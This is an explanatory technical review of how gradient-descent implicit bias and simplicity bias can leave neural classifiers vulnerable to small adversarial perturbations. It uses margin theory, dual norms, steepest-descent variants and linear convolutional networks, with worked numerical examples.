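# Implicit bias and simplicity bias of gradient training as causes of adversarial non-robustness

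## Robustness, margins and what gradient training selects

A neural network classifier is a function with very many adjustable weights that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a label. Training usually sets the weights by gradient descent, which starts from random values and repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of labelled examples. Networks trained this way label new photographs accurately, but a change too small for a person to notice can make them err. An *adversarial perturbation* is a change of this kind, chosen to make the classifier err and bounded in some stated measure of size. One explanation is that many settings of the weights fit the same examples, some of them much more robust to these perturbations than others, and gradient descent tends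 to find one that is not robust.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues revealed the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took correctly classified images and searched numerically for the smallest change that would make a network give each one a chosen wrong label. With changes that a viewer can hardly see, they got AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, to label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". They also tested networks on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel made a small network misread every training image, while random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger change, caused no errors in the same network. The errors therefore depend far more on the direction of the change than on its size. A sizeable share of the altered images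 also fooled networks with other architectures or networks trained on a separate set of examples, so the errors are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a way to build a perturbation with much less computation. They changed every input value of a photograph by the same tiny amount, in whichever direction raised the loss. In their attack on GoogLeNet, the amount was 0.007 on the network's input scale, which corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The overview *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that the label of one image altered this way changed from panda to gibbon.

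### Measuring a perturbation

Three measures of size, or norms, recur in this literature. The *sup norm* of a perturbation is the largest absolute change to any coordinate. The *l1 norm* is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates, and the *Euclidean norm* is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in the sup norm, 2.8 in the Euclidean norm and 78.4 in the l1 norm. Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 in all three. Of these two changes, an attacker with a sup-norm budget of 0.1 can therefore make only the first, while an attacker with an l1 budget of 1 can make only the second. Neither budget matches human perception perfectly.

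For a given norm, the *robust radius* of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. *DeepFool* (2015) defines it this way and introduced an algorithm for estimating it. *Robust accuracy* at size ε is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation of size at most ε; at ε = 0 it is ordinary accuracy. Nobody can check every perturbation for a large network, so experimenters run a search, called an attack, and count the inputs that are labeled correctly under every perturbation it tries. A weak attack can miss perturbations that cause errors, so it can overestimate robust accuracy but cannot underestimate it.

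A classifier is *non-robust* when its robust radius is much smaller than the radius another classifier achieves on the same data. The comparison is necessary because the data can also limit the radius. If examples of two classes are very close together, every accurate classifier has a small radius there, however it was trained.

### The distance to a linear boundary

Most of the theory starts from an exact formula for the robust radius of a linear classifier. A linear classifier has one weight per input coordinate and predicts the label +1 or −1 from the sign of the weighted sum $w \cdot x$, so its decision boundary is the set of inputs where $w \cdot x = 0$. Adding a perturbation δ changes the sum by $w \cdot \delta$, so to reach the boundary, an attacker needs $w \cdot \delta = -w \cdot x$.

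How much can a perturbation of size ε change the sum? Under a sup-norm budget every coordinate may move by ε. The worst choice moves each one with or against the sign of its weight, and the changes add up to ε times the l1 norm of $w$. With a Euclidean budget the most damaging direction is along $w$ itself, and the change is ε times the Euclidean norm of $w$. An attacker with an l1 budget does best to spend all of it on the coordinate with the largest weight, which gives ε times the sup norm of $w$. In each case the greatest output change per unit of perturbation is the *dual norm* of $w$, written $\|w\|_*$. The sup and l1 norms are dual to each other and the Euclidean norm is its own dual. Setting $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ equal to $|w \cdot x|$ gives

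$$\text{distance from } x \text{ to the boundary} = \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|_*}.$$

*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version, reviving a result from the older field of robust optimization. Finding the linear classifier with the largest robust radius on a training set therefore amounts to finding the one with the smallest dual norm among those whose output has the correct sign and a magnitude of at least 1 on every example.

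The sup-norm case shows why high-dimensional inputs are a problem. If the weights have average magnitude $m$ and there are $d$ coordinates, a sup-norm perturbation of size ε can change the output by $\varepsilon m d$. This change grows with $d$ even though the perturbation's sup norm stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues considered this the main cause of adversarial examples and argued that neural networks behave too linearly to avoid it.

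A made-up dataset of two points shows how much the choice of norm matters. The first point is labelled +1, and its first coordinate is 1 and its other 100 coordinates are all 0.2. The second point is the negative of the first and is labelled −1. The three classifiers below label both points correctly. The formula gives each classifier's robust radius, which is the same at both points.

| Classifier | Weights | Sup norm | Euclidean norm | l1 norm |
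|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 on the first coordinate, 0 elsewhere | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 on the first coordinate, 0.2 elsewhere | 0.24 | 2.24 | 5.00 |
| C | 1 on every coordinate | 0.21 | 2.09 | 21.00 |

Each classifier is the best possible in one column. B is as robust as any linear classifier can be against Euclidean perturbations, but its radius against sup-norm perturbations is less than a quarter of A's. Whether B counts as robust therefore depends on the norm.

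### Why fitting the data leaves a choice

A dataset is *linearly separable* if some linear classifier labels every example correctly. Usually, if one does, infinitely many do. In the example above, half of all possible weight directions separate the two points. Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that many classifiers also fit the data whenever inputs have more coordinates than there are examples. The same is true of networks with more weights than training examples, and large image networks can fit even randomly assigned labels.

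The usual losses do little to narrow the choice. The signed output $u$ on an example is the network's output multiplied by the true label, so $u$ is positive exactly when the prediction is correct. The exponential loss $e^{-u}$ and the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-u})$ nearly coincide for large $u$, and both fall towards zero as $u$ grows but never reach it. Once a linear classifier separates the data, doubling all its weights lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so no finite weights minimise the loss. The weights keep growing, and only their direction affects the decisions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as steady growth in the length of the weight vector while its direction slowly rotates.

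The final direction depends on the tail of the loss. With an exponential tail, an example with signed output 10 gets about 22,000 times as much weight in the gradient as one with signed output 20, so late training responds almost entirely to the examples with the smallest signed outputs. This is the intuition behind the theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) that gradient descent on a linear classifier converges in direction to the separator with the greatest Euclidean distance to its nearest example. On the two-point dataset, that separator is B. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the result fails for losses with heavy enough tails.

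### Input margin and parameter margin

Two different quantities go by the name "margin", and much of the later argument turns on keeping them apart.

The *input margin* of a data point is its distance to the decision boundary, measured in input space in a stated norm. For a correctly labelled point it is the same thing as the robust radius. The *parameter margin* is the smallest signed output on the training set, normalised by the size of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, define it for *homogeneous* networks, those whose output is multiplied by a fixed power $c^L$ when all weights are multiplied by $c$. Fully connected networks of ReLU units (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, and $L$ is then the number of layers. With θ for the list of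 all weights and $u_{\min}(\theta)$ for the smallest signed output, the parameter margin is

$$\frac{u_{\min}(\theta)}{\|\theta\|_2^{L}}.$$

Without the division a network could raise its margin simply by scaling up its weights.

For a plain linear classifier, $L$ is 1, θ is $w$, and the parameter margin equals the Euclidean input margin of the nearest example. The two margins no longer agree once a second layer is added, even if the network still computes a linear function. Suppose each input coordinate passes through its own two weights, $a_i$ and $b_i$, so that the output is the sum of $a_i b_i x_i$ and the effective linear weight is $w_i = a_i b_i$. Since $a_i^2 + b_i^2$ is at least $2|a_i b_i|$, the squared length of the weights is at least twice the l1 norm of $w$, and a balanced choice of $a_i$ and $b_i$ attains that bound. The best parameter margin for a given $w$ is then half its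 *sup-norm* input margin. On the two-point dataset, this is 0.5 for classifier A and about 0.12 for B, although B has more than twice A's Euclidean input margin. The network with the larger parameter margin is therefore easier to fool with a Euclidean perturbation here. Vardi's survey reports that gradient training of such "diagonal" networks tends towards the solutions that have larger parameter margins in this calculation.

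The link is even weaker in nonlinear networks. If the output can change by at most $K$ per unit of distance in input space, a point with signed output $u$ lies at least $u/K$ from the boundary. A large parameter margin can therefore guarantee some robustness, but this is only a lower bound on the input margin, which may be far below what another network achieves. Lyu and Li, who prove that gradient training tends to increase the parameter margin of homogeneous networks, suggested that training for longer might improve robustness, and they observed noticeable gains in Euclidean robustness on training and test images. But comparing longer training with shorter training doesn't show whether a much more robust network also fits the data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, identify cases where a much more robust two-layer network fits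 the data but gradient training doesn't find it. They conclude that a large parameter margin can conflict with robustness.

### The question

*Implicit bias* is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach particular solutions among all those that fit the data, even though no term in the loss favours them. For example, gradient descent on a linear classifier with the logistic loss maximises the distance to the boundary, although the loss has no term for that distance.

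*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest predictive feature and ignore more complex ones. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour separates them well except for polar bears, while shape is a more complex feature but separates them almost perfectly.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general rigorous definition. Researchers have mostly demonstrated simplicity bias on data they constructed themselves. Implicit bias is the broader term and does not imply harm. Researchers studied it mainly to explain why networks do well on new data. Shah and colleagues note that the theorem for linear classifiers predicts solutions with the largest possible margin, which ought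 to resist perturbation, yet trained networks are fragile. If implicit bias explains the fragility, it must favour something other than the input margin in the attacker's norm.

If a robust classifier exists and fits the data, why does training return a different one? Goodfellow and colleagues came close to asking this in 2014, when they observed that a network with one sufficiently large hidden layer can represent functions that resist perturbation, but that this does not guarantee training will find one. There is some evidence that robust classifiers exist for real images. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) finds that the distances between classes in four image datasets are much larger than the perturbations normally used in experiments, and proves that such separation is enough for an accurate and robust classifier to exist.

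A robust classifier can exist without being learnable from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size there are families of problems in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy. The training examples in those problems do not contain the information that robustness requires, so replacing gradient descent would not help. A rival account holds that networks are vulnerable even before training. Vardi and colleagues cite several proofs that networks with random weights, like those at the start of training, already have small adversarial perturbations, but they reply that trained weights are not random, so those proofs may not carry over.

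No single method settles whether the biases of gradient training cause adversarial non-robustness. A theorem can establish that training must end at a non-robust network even though a robust one fits the same examples, but only under its assumptions about architecture and data. Experimenters who plant a simple feature and a complex one in artificial data know that a robust alternative exists and can check which feature the network uses, but natural images may not have the same structure. Measurements on networks trained on natural images can locate the directions in which a network is fragile, though they usually don't reveal what a robust network would look like or what produced the fragility. The most direct test of a causal claim is to change the optimizer, the objective or the data and hold the rest fixed. Even then, a new optimizer may also change how closely the network fits the data,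 and that could explain a difference in robustness.

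## Theorems on linear classifiers and sup-norm attacks

For linear classifiers, theorems establish exactly which separator gradient descent finds and how much less robust it is than the best one. The gap depends on the attacker's norm. Gradient descent finds the linear classifier that is most robust to Euclidean perturbations on the training set, but this classifier can be many times easier to fool with sup-norm perturbations than the one most robust to them.

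### The limit of gradient descent

The theorem of Soudry and colleagues applies to any linearly separable dataset and any smooth, decreasing loss whose slope has an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. To shorten the formulas, let $x_n$ stand for the $n$-th training input multiplied by its label, so that a classifier is correct on example $n$ exactly when $w \cdot x_n > 0$. If the step size is small enough, then from any starting point the weights after $t$ steps have the form

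$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t).$$

Here $\hat w$ is the vector of smallest Euclidean length with $\hat w \cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every example. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The first term grows faster, so the direction of $w(t)$ approaches that of $\hat w$. A hard-margin support vector machine finds the same separator by explicitly maximising the margin.

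The reason is easiest to see for the exponential loss. For every example $n$, each gradient step adds the step size times $e^{-w \cdot x_n} x_n$ to the weights $w$.

1. The weights grow without limit. As noted earlier, no finite weights minimise the loss on separable data. Gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient to zero, and here the gradient can vanish only as every signed output goes to infinity.
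2. The nearest examples take over, because of the loss's exponential tail. If the direction of the weights settles at some vector $v$, these are the examples with the smallest $v \cdot x_n$, called support vectors.
3. The direction becomes a mixture of support vectors. The weights are the starting point plus the sum of all steps so far. Late steps consist almost entirely of support vectors with positive coefficients, and everything else becomes negligible as the weights grow.
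4. Such a mixture has the widest margin. Rescale $v$ so that its smallest output is 1. It then satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the first-order optimality conditions of a constrained problem, for the task of finding the shortest $w$ with every output at least 1. In general a KKT point need not be the best solution, but this problem is convex, so $v$ has to point along $\hat w$.

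Step 2 assumes that the direction converges. The full proof has to establish this and explain the logarithm. The signed output $u$ of a support vector increases by an amount proportional to $e^{-u}$ at each step, so $u$ grows like $\log t$. The term $\hat w \log t$ grows by about $\hat w / t$ per step, which cancels the leading part of the gradient. For almost every dataset, the increments left over for $\rho(t)$ have a finite sum.

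Convergence is very slow. For almost every dataset, the distance between the current direction and the limit shrinks as $1/\log t$. The gap between the current margin and the best margin also shrinks as $1/\log t$, while the loss falls as $1/t$. Halving an error proportional to $1/\log t$ requires squaring the number of steps.

The theorem covers classifiers without a bias term, a constant added to the output. People commonly add one by giving every input an extra coordinate fixed at 1, whose weight $b$ acts as the bias. Soudry and colleagues note that gradient descent then minimises $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, whereas the true margin depends on $\|w\|$ alone. An attacker cannot perturb the fixed coordinate, so the classifier that gradient descent converges to is no longer exactly the most robust one.

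### Steepest descent in other norms

Gradient descent takes the best small step when the Euclidean norm measures the size of the step. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, asked what happens with a different norm. *Steepest descent* in a norm $\|\cdot\|$ picks the step $v$ that minimises

$$\nabla L(w) \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\|v\|^2,$$

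where $L$ is the loss, and then scales it by the step size. The first term is the predicted change in the loss and the second is a charge for the size of the step. With the Euclidean norm this is gradient descent. The l1 norm charges for the total movement of all weights, so the best step changes only the weight with the largest gradient, and the method is *coordinate descent*. Under the sup norm, once one weight moves by some amount, the others can move just as far for free. *Sign descent* therefore moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss.

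For the exponential loss, separable data and step sizes below a stated limit, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\ \min_n \frac{w(t)\cdot x_n}{\|w(t)\|} \;=\; \max_{\|w\|\le 1}\ \min_n\, w\cdot x_n .$$

Each method thus maximises the smallest signed output relative to the size of the weights in its own norm. Equivalently, it finds the separator with the smallest such norm among those whose signed outputs are all at least 1.

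The proof bounds how much the loss falls per unit of movement. Let γ be the maximum on the right. Some separator of norm 1 attains it, and moving the weights in that separator's direction raises every signed output by at least γ per unit of distance, so the exponential loss $L$ falls at a rate of at least $\gamma L$. The steepest-descent step reduces the loss at least this fast, because it is the best step for its size. Apart from the effect of the loss's curvature, which the step-size limit controls, $\log L$ therefore drops by at least γ for each unit the weights travel. After a distance $S$, $-\log L$ is at least $\gamma S$ minus a constant. The smallest signed output is at least $-\log L$, since the loss includes that example's term, and the norm of the weights is at most $S$ plus its starting value. The ratio of the smallest signed output to the norm of the weights must therefore approach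 γ, which it cannot exceed.

Part of this was known from AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many weak predictors into a strong one. AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, with one coordinate per weak predictor, and earlier work had shown that it maximises the margin relative to the l1 norm if its steps are small enough. If each step instead minimises the loss along its coordinate, coordinate descent can converge to a different direction.

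### Which optimizer suits which attack

Training a linear classifier to minimise one norm of its weights makes it robust to attacks measured in the dual norm. This follows from a result that Faghri and colleagues revived from robust optimization. Among the linear classifiers whose signed output is at least 1 on every training example, the most robust is the one whose weights are smallest in the dual of the attacker's norm. This criterion doesn't depend on a perturbation budget or a particular loss.

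Steepest descent in a norm minimises that norm of the weights, so it gives the best protection against attacks bounded in the *dual* of that norm. Faghri and colleagues state that, in the three main cases, gradient descent is maximally robust to Euclidean attacks, coordinate descent to sup-norm attacks and sign descent to l1 attacks.

A larger version of the earlier two-point dataset shows the size of the effect. Let the first coordinate of $x$ be 1 and the other 400 be 0.1. The points $x$ and $-x$ have labels +1 and −1, and the classifier has no bias term. Each method starts with all weights at zero, and the gradient is always a multiple of $x$. Gradient descent therefore moves along $x$. Coordinate descent always selects the first coordinate, whose gradient is ten times as large as any other, so the other 400 weights stay at zero. Sign descent raises all 401 weights equally.

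| Method | Norm that measures its steps | Final weights | Sup-norm radius | Euclidean radius | l1 radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean | proportional to $x$ | 0.122 | 2.24 | 5.00 |
| Coordinate descent | l1 | first coordinate only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sign descent | sup | all equal | 0.102 | 2.05 | 41.00 |

For gradient descent, $w = x$, and the signed output is $1 + 400 \times 0.01 = 5$. The l1 norm of $w$ is $1 + 400 \times 0.1 = 41$, so the sup-norm radius is $5/41 = 0.122$. The Euclidean norm is $\sqrt 5$, so the Euclidean radius is $5/\sqrt5 = 2.24$. The sup-norm radius is about one eighth of that of the classifier that coordinate descent finds on the same data, but no linear classifier has a larger Euclidean radius.

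Sign descent is the wrong choice against sup-norm attacks. The worst sup-norm perturbation of a linear classifier follows the signs of the weights and does the most damage when the weights are spread over many coordinates. Sign descent spreads them as evenly as possible. With all weights equal to 1, the signed output on $x$ is 41, and the worst sup-norm perturbation of size 0.1 reduces it by 40.1.

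The terms in the literature can cause the same confusion. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) extends the sign-descent result to more than two classes and describes the limit as the "max-norm margin". *Flavors of Margin* (2024), which extends the steepest-descent theory to homogeneous networks, says that sign descent is biased towards maximising the l1 margin. Both describe the same bias, but "max-norm" refers to the norm of the weights and "l1" to the norm that measures distance between inputs.

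On a two-point dataset of this kind, the best sup-norm radius is the largest coordinate of $x$ in absolute value, and gradient descent achieves $\|x\|_2^2 / \|x\|_1$. The ratio of the best radius to the achieved one is at most $(1+\sqrt d)/2$, reached when one coordinate is 1 and the other $d-1$ are all about $1/\sqrt d$. This maximum is 10.5 for 401 coordinates and about 194 for the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image. The shortfall can therefore grow with the input dimension, but only when the data have a few strong coordinates and very many weak ones that all agree with the label.

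Goodfellow and colleagues claim that linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples. Faghri and colleagues reply that linear models are not inherently weak. In the example, the coordinate-descent classifier is as linear as the other two, and its sup-norm radius of 1 is the largest that *any* classifier, linear or not, can guarantee at both points, because the origin is at sup-norm distance 1 from each of them and can have only one label. On this dataset, the fragility comes from which linear function training selected. In *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*, Faghri (2022) hypothesizes that the robustness of deep networks also depends on the implicit and explicit mechanisms of training.

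### Experiments on linear models

Faghri and colleagues checked the pairing of optimizers and attacks on artificial data, drawing points from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions and labelling them with a random linear classifier. The ratio of dimensions to examples was 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, so the training sets ranged from 100 points down to about three. They trained linear classifiers on each set with coordinate descent, gradient descent and sign descent for 10,000 steps, using three random seeds and learning rates tuned between 0.00001 and 50.

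To measure robustness, they attacked the training points with perturbations of increasing size and recorded the largest size at which the classifier made no errors. They also computed the margins directly and compared them with the exact optimum from a convex solver. Weak attacks are not a concern here because the worst perturbation of a linear model has an exact formula.

The results agreed with the theory. Coordinate descent gave the most robust classifier against sup-norm attacks, gradient descent against Euclidean attacks, and sign descent against l1 attacks. The differences grew with the number of dimensions per example, which makes sense because having fewer examples relative to dimensions leaves more separators to choose from. Coordinate descent stopped slightly short of the exact optimum. Faghri and colleagues attribute this to the limited number of steps, since coordinate descent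 converges more slowly than gradient descent.

They also tried adding a penalty on the norm of the weights to the loss. An earlier theorem of Rosset and co-authors implies that, as the strength of the penalty goes to zero, the minimiser approaches the separator with the largest margin relative to the penalised norm. An l1 penalty should therefore give maximal sup-norm robustness even if the optimizer is not coordinate descent. In the experiments it nearly did, with a small gap because numerical errors prevented the use of extremely weak penalties. This is good evidence that the implicit bias matters here only because the loss without a penalty does not determine which separator is chosen. Adding the penalty is also more practical than changing the optimizer, because coordinate descent updates only one weight at a time and, as *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*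 (2024) notes, is hard to scale to large models.

These experiments confirm the theorems in settings built to satisfy their assumptions, but they give little evidence of how large the effect would be on natural data, and random data is a mild case. In a single example with 100 standard normal coordinates, the largest coordinate is typically about 2.7 in absolute value, so coordinate descent reaches a sup-norm radius of about 2.7, while gradient descent reaches about 1.25. The ratio is a little over 2, and with 150,528 such coordinates it would still be under 4, compared with the worst case of 194. Whether gradient descent's preference for small Euclidean norm seriously reduces robustness therefore depends on how predictive information is spread over the coordinates.

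### Where the theorems stop

The radii so far are all measured at training points, and robustness there does not guarantee accuracy on new inputs. Suppose new inputs are $x$ or $-x$ from the 401-coordinate example plus independent standard normal noise in each coordinate. Gradient descent's classifier labels 98.7% of them correctly and coordinate descent's only 84.1%, because gradient descent's classifier averages over many weak coordinates, which cancels noise. But under sup-norm perturbations of size 0.1, robust accuracy is about 66% for gradient descent and 82% for coordinate descent. The bias that reduces sup-norm robustness can therefore improve ordinary accuracy, so "to blame" is perhaps too simple a description even in the linear case.

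Real training also stops long before the limit. In the 401-coordinate example, suppose the starting weights include a component of length 1 perpendicular to $x$. The gradient never changes this component, so it shrinks only relative to the growing part along $x$. With the exponential loss and a step size of 0.1, it is still 24% as long as the part along $x$ after 10,000 steps. Reaching 10% takes about five billion steps, by which time the loss is around $4 \times 10^{-10}$. The perpendicular component does little harm in this example, since the Euclidean radius after 10,000 steps is already 2.17 out of a possible 2.24. With several support vectors, the margin after $t$ steps can fall short of its maximum by an amount of order $1/\log t$.

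Some of this slowness is avoidable. Nacson and colleagues show that, within the family of losses they study, $1/\log t$ is the best possible rate for a fixed step size, but that increasing the step size during training can compensate for the vanishing gradient. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), normalised gradient descent closes the margin gap at a rate of $1/t$, and accelerated methods at $\log t / t^2$. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) proves that gradient descent is biased toward the largest Euclidean margin at any constant step size, even one that makes the loss oscillate at first.

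Changing the training method or the loss can have a larger effect on the implicit bias. Training normally estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Gradient descent keeps its bias with this sampling, but the known guarantees for steepest descent in general are more qualified. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) proves that a correction called variance reduction restores the full-data bias at every batch size, though it may slow convergence. Gunasekar and colleagues found that the limit of AdaGrad, which rescales each weight's step by its past gradients, can depend on the starting point and step size. With the squared loss, gradient descent ends at the fitting solution nearest to its starting point. Steepest descent in other norms follows no such simple rule with this loss, and Gunasekar and colleagues give a two-example dataset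 on which its endpoint changes with the step size.

Separability is a further assumption, and *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) analyses gradient descent without it. The analysis divides the data into a part that a linear classifier can separate and a remainder on which the loss has a finite optimum. The weights converge to that optimum in the directions spanned by the remainder and keep growing along the maximum-margin direction of the separable part. If the classes overlap so much that there is no separable part, the weights converge to a finite vector that balances the losses on all examples, with no special role for those nearest the boundary. The notion of a maximally robust classifier does not apply in this case either, since no linear classifier labels every training point correctly even without perturbations.

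The largest gap in the argument is between linear classifiers and networks, and it affects both halves. The formula for the robust radius requires the output to change at a constant rate. Faghri and colleagues show that a version of the formula, with the gradient of the output in place of $w$, holds for a network that is exactly linear in a neighbourhood of each training point. It fails if the output is not linear within the radius. A network's output can have almost no gradient at a data point and still change steeply a short distance away, so a small gradient does not prove robustness.

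The theorem about the optimizer carries over to neural networks only in special cases. Soudry and colleagues extend theirs to ReLU networks in which only one layer is trained, provided the loss goes to zero and the units eventually stop switching on and off. They also trained a full convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and saw behaviour much like what the linear theory predicts. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error on held-out images from 12.4% to 8.9%. Some kind of margin may well have been growing over that period, but they measured accuracy, not robust radii.

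When all layers train, the available results concern the norm of the network's parameters, and it is hard to translate them into a property of the function the network computes. The architecture alone can change which norm of $w$ gradient descent tends to make small. On a plain linear classifier, gradient descent favours a small Euclidean norm. On the diagonal networks described earlier, it tends towards a small l1 norm, which is the right norm for resisting sup-norm attacks. On linear convolutional networks, it favours a small norm of the Fourier coefficients of $w$.

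## Theorems on linear convolutional networks and Fourier sparsity

Without activation functions, a convolutional network can represent the same linear classifiers as a plain linear model, but training it with gradient descent leads to a different one, because this training favours weights made up of few frequencies. The resulting classifier resists perturbations spread thinly over all frequencies, but an attacker can easily fool it by concentrating the perturbation on the frequencies it uses.

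### Frequencies and convolution

The *discrete Fourier transform* writes a list of $D$ numbers, such as a row of pixels, as a sum of waves. The wave of frequency 0 is constant, that of frequency 1 rises and falls once across the row, and the fastest wave alternates from one pixel to the next. The *Fourier coefficient* $\hat x[k]$ is a complex number whose magnitude is the strength of the wave of frequency $k$ and whose angle, or phase, determines where the peaks fall. With the usual scaling, the transform preserves Euclidean length and the output of a linear classifier, since $w \cdot x$ equals the sum of $\hat w[k]\,\hat x[k]^*$ over all frequencies, where the star flips the sign of the phase.

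A convolutional layer slides a list of weights, called a filter or kernel, along the input and computes a weighted sum at each position. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, studied networks with one or more convolutional layers, followed by a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the last one's output. Each filter is as long as the input ("full-width") and wraps around from the last pixel to the first ("circular"). Every layer is linear, so the network computes $w \cdot x$ for some $w$, and suitable filters can produce any $w$.

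Shifting a wave along the row does not change its frequency, and neither does adding shifted copies of it together. A filter can therefore only strengthen, weaken or shift each wave, which amounts to multiplying its coefficient by one complex number. For a single filter $a$ and a final layer $b$,

$$\hat w[k] = \hat a[k]\,\hat b[k].$$

This is the diagonal network from earlier, with frequencies in place of pixels. By the same calculation, favoring small weights in the network means favoring a small $\ell_1$ norm of the Fourier coefficients of $w$.

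### The theorem

Gunasekar and colleagues prove that, with the exponential loss and linearly separable data, gradient descent on the two-layer network converges in direction to the solution of

$$\min_w \sum_k |\hat w[k]| \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x_n \ge 1 \ \text{for every } n,$$

where $x_n$ is again the $n$-th input multiplied by its label. For a network with $L$ layers, the quantity to minimise becomes $\sum_k |\hat w[k]|^{2/L}$. A fully connected linear network with one output behaves differently. At any depth it converges to the same separator as a plain linear classifier, the one with the largest Euclidean margin.

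Suppose a classifier's weight is all at one frequency, and we split it equally between two. The squared Euclidean norm halves, so fully connected networks favour the split if the data allow it. The two-layer convolutional penalty stays the same, but the three-layer penalty rises by 26% and the four-layer penalty by 41%. Deeper convolutional networks therefore favour sparser spectra.

The theorem assumes that during training the loss goes to zero, the weights and gradients converge in direction, and the phases converge. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) later weakened the convergence assumptions. With three or more layers, the problem is also no longer convex, and the theorem guarantees only a KKT point, which may be far from the sparsest solution.

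### The two-point case

Take two points $x$ and $-x$ with labels +1 and −1. The output $w \cdot x$ is at most the largest $|\hat x[k]|$ times $\sum_k |\hat w[k]|$. The classifier that reaches an output of 1 with the smallest $\sum_k |\hat w[k]|$ therefore puts all its weight on the frequency where $|\hat x[k]|$ is largest, with a matching phase.

In a two-layer network, the weight at each frequency grows at a rate proportional to its current size and to the strength of $x$ at that frequency, so growth compounds and the strongest frequency eventually dominates. *Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) describes the same behaviour in two-layer diagonal networks trained on a single example. With three layers, the outcome is less predictable. Each weight grows in proportion to its own square, and if all layers start out equal and in phase with $x$, the frequency with the largest product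 of starting weight and strength in $x$ dominates. The network can therefore end up relying on a frequency that is weak in $x$ if its starting weight is large enough.

As a made-up example, let $x$ have 1,000 pixels and be the sum of 401 waves with different frequencies and random phases. The first wave has Euclidean length 1 and each of the others has length 0.1.

| Linear network | Final weights | Radius, sup norm of Fourier coefficients | Radius, Euclidean | Radius, sup norm of pixels |
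|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | proportional to $x$ | 0.086 | 2.24 | about 0.09 |
| Two-layer convolutional | strongest wave only | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

The convolutional network is about eight times as robust in one norm and less than half as robust in the other two. An attacker can fool it by removing the strongest wave and adding a little of its reverse. This changes no pixel by much more than 0.045 and leaves the other 400 waves, which hold four fifths of the squared length of $x$, unchanged. The same change would lower the fully connected network's output only from 5 to about 4. Both networks can represent the same functions and were trained on the same data with the same loss and algorithm, so the difference in robustness is entirely due to the architecture.

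### The norm in which the network is robust

The first column of radii follows from the dual-norm formula. The sup and l1 norms are dual for Fourier coefficients, as they are for pixels, so the robust radius is $|w \cdot x| / \sum_k |\hat w[k]|$. Since gradient descent on the two-layer network minimises this l1 norm, it finds the linear classifier with the largest radius in the sup norm of the Fourier coefficients. Faghri and colleagues derived this result, and their experiments on artificial data agree with it, although the convolutional network approached the optimum slowly and stopped slightly short of it.

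A guarantee in the Fourier norm protects the classifier well against attacks on a few pixels, because changing one pixel by $s$ changes every Fourier coefficient by only $s/\sqrt D$. But if all pixels change by $\varepsilon$ in step with a wave, almost the whole perturbation can fall on one frequency, where its coefficient can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt D$, or $32\varepsilon$ for one colour channel of a 32-by-32 image. The guarantee therefore implies little robustness to the sup-norm attacks that experimenters use most.

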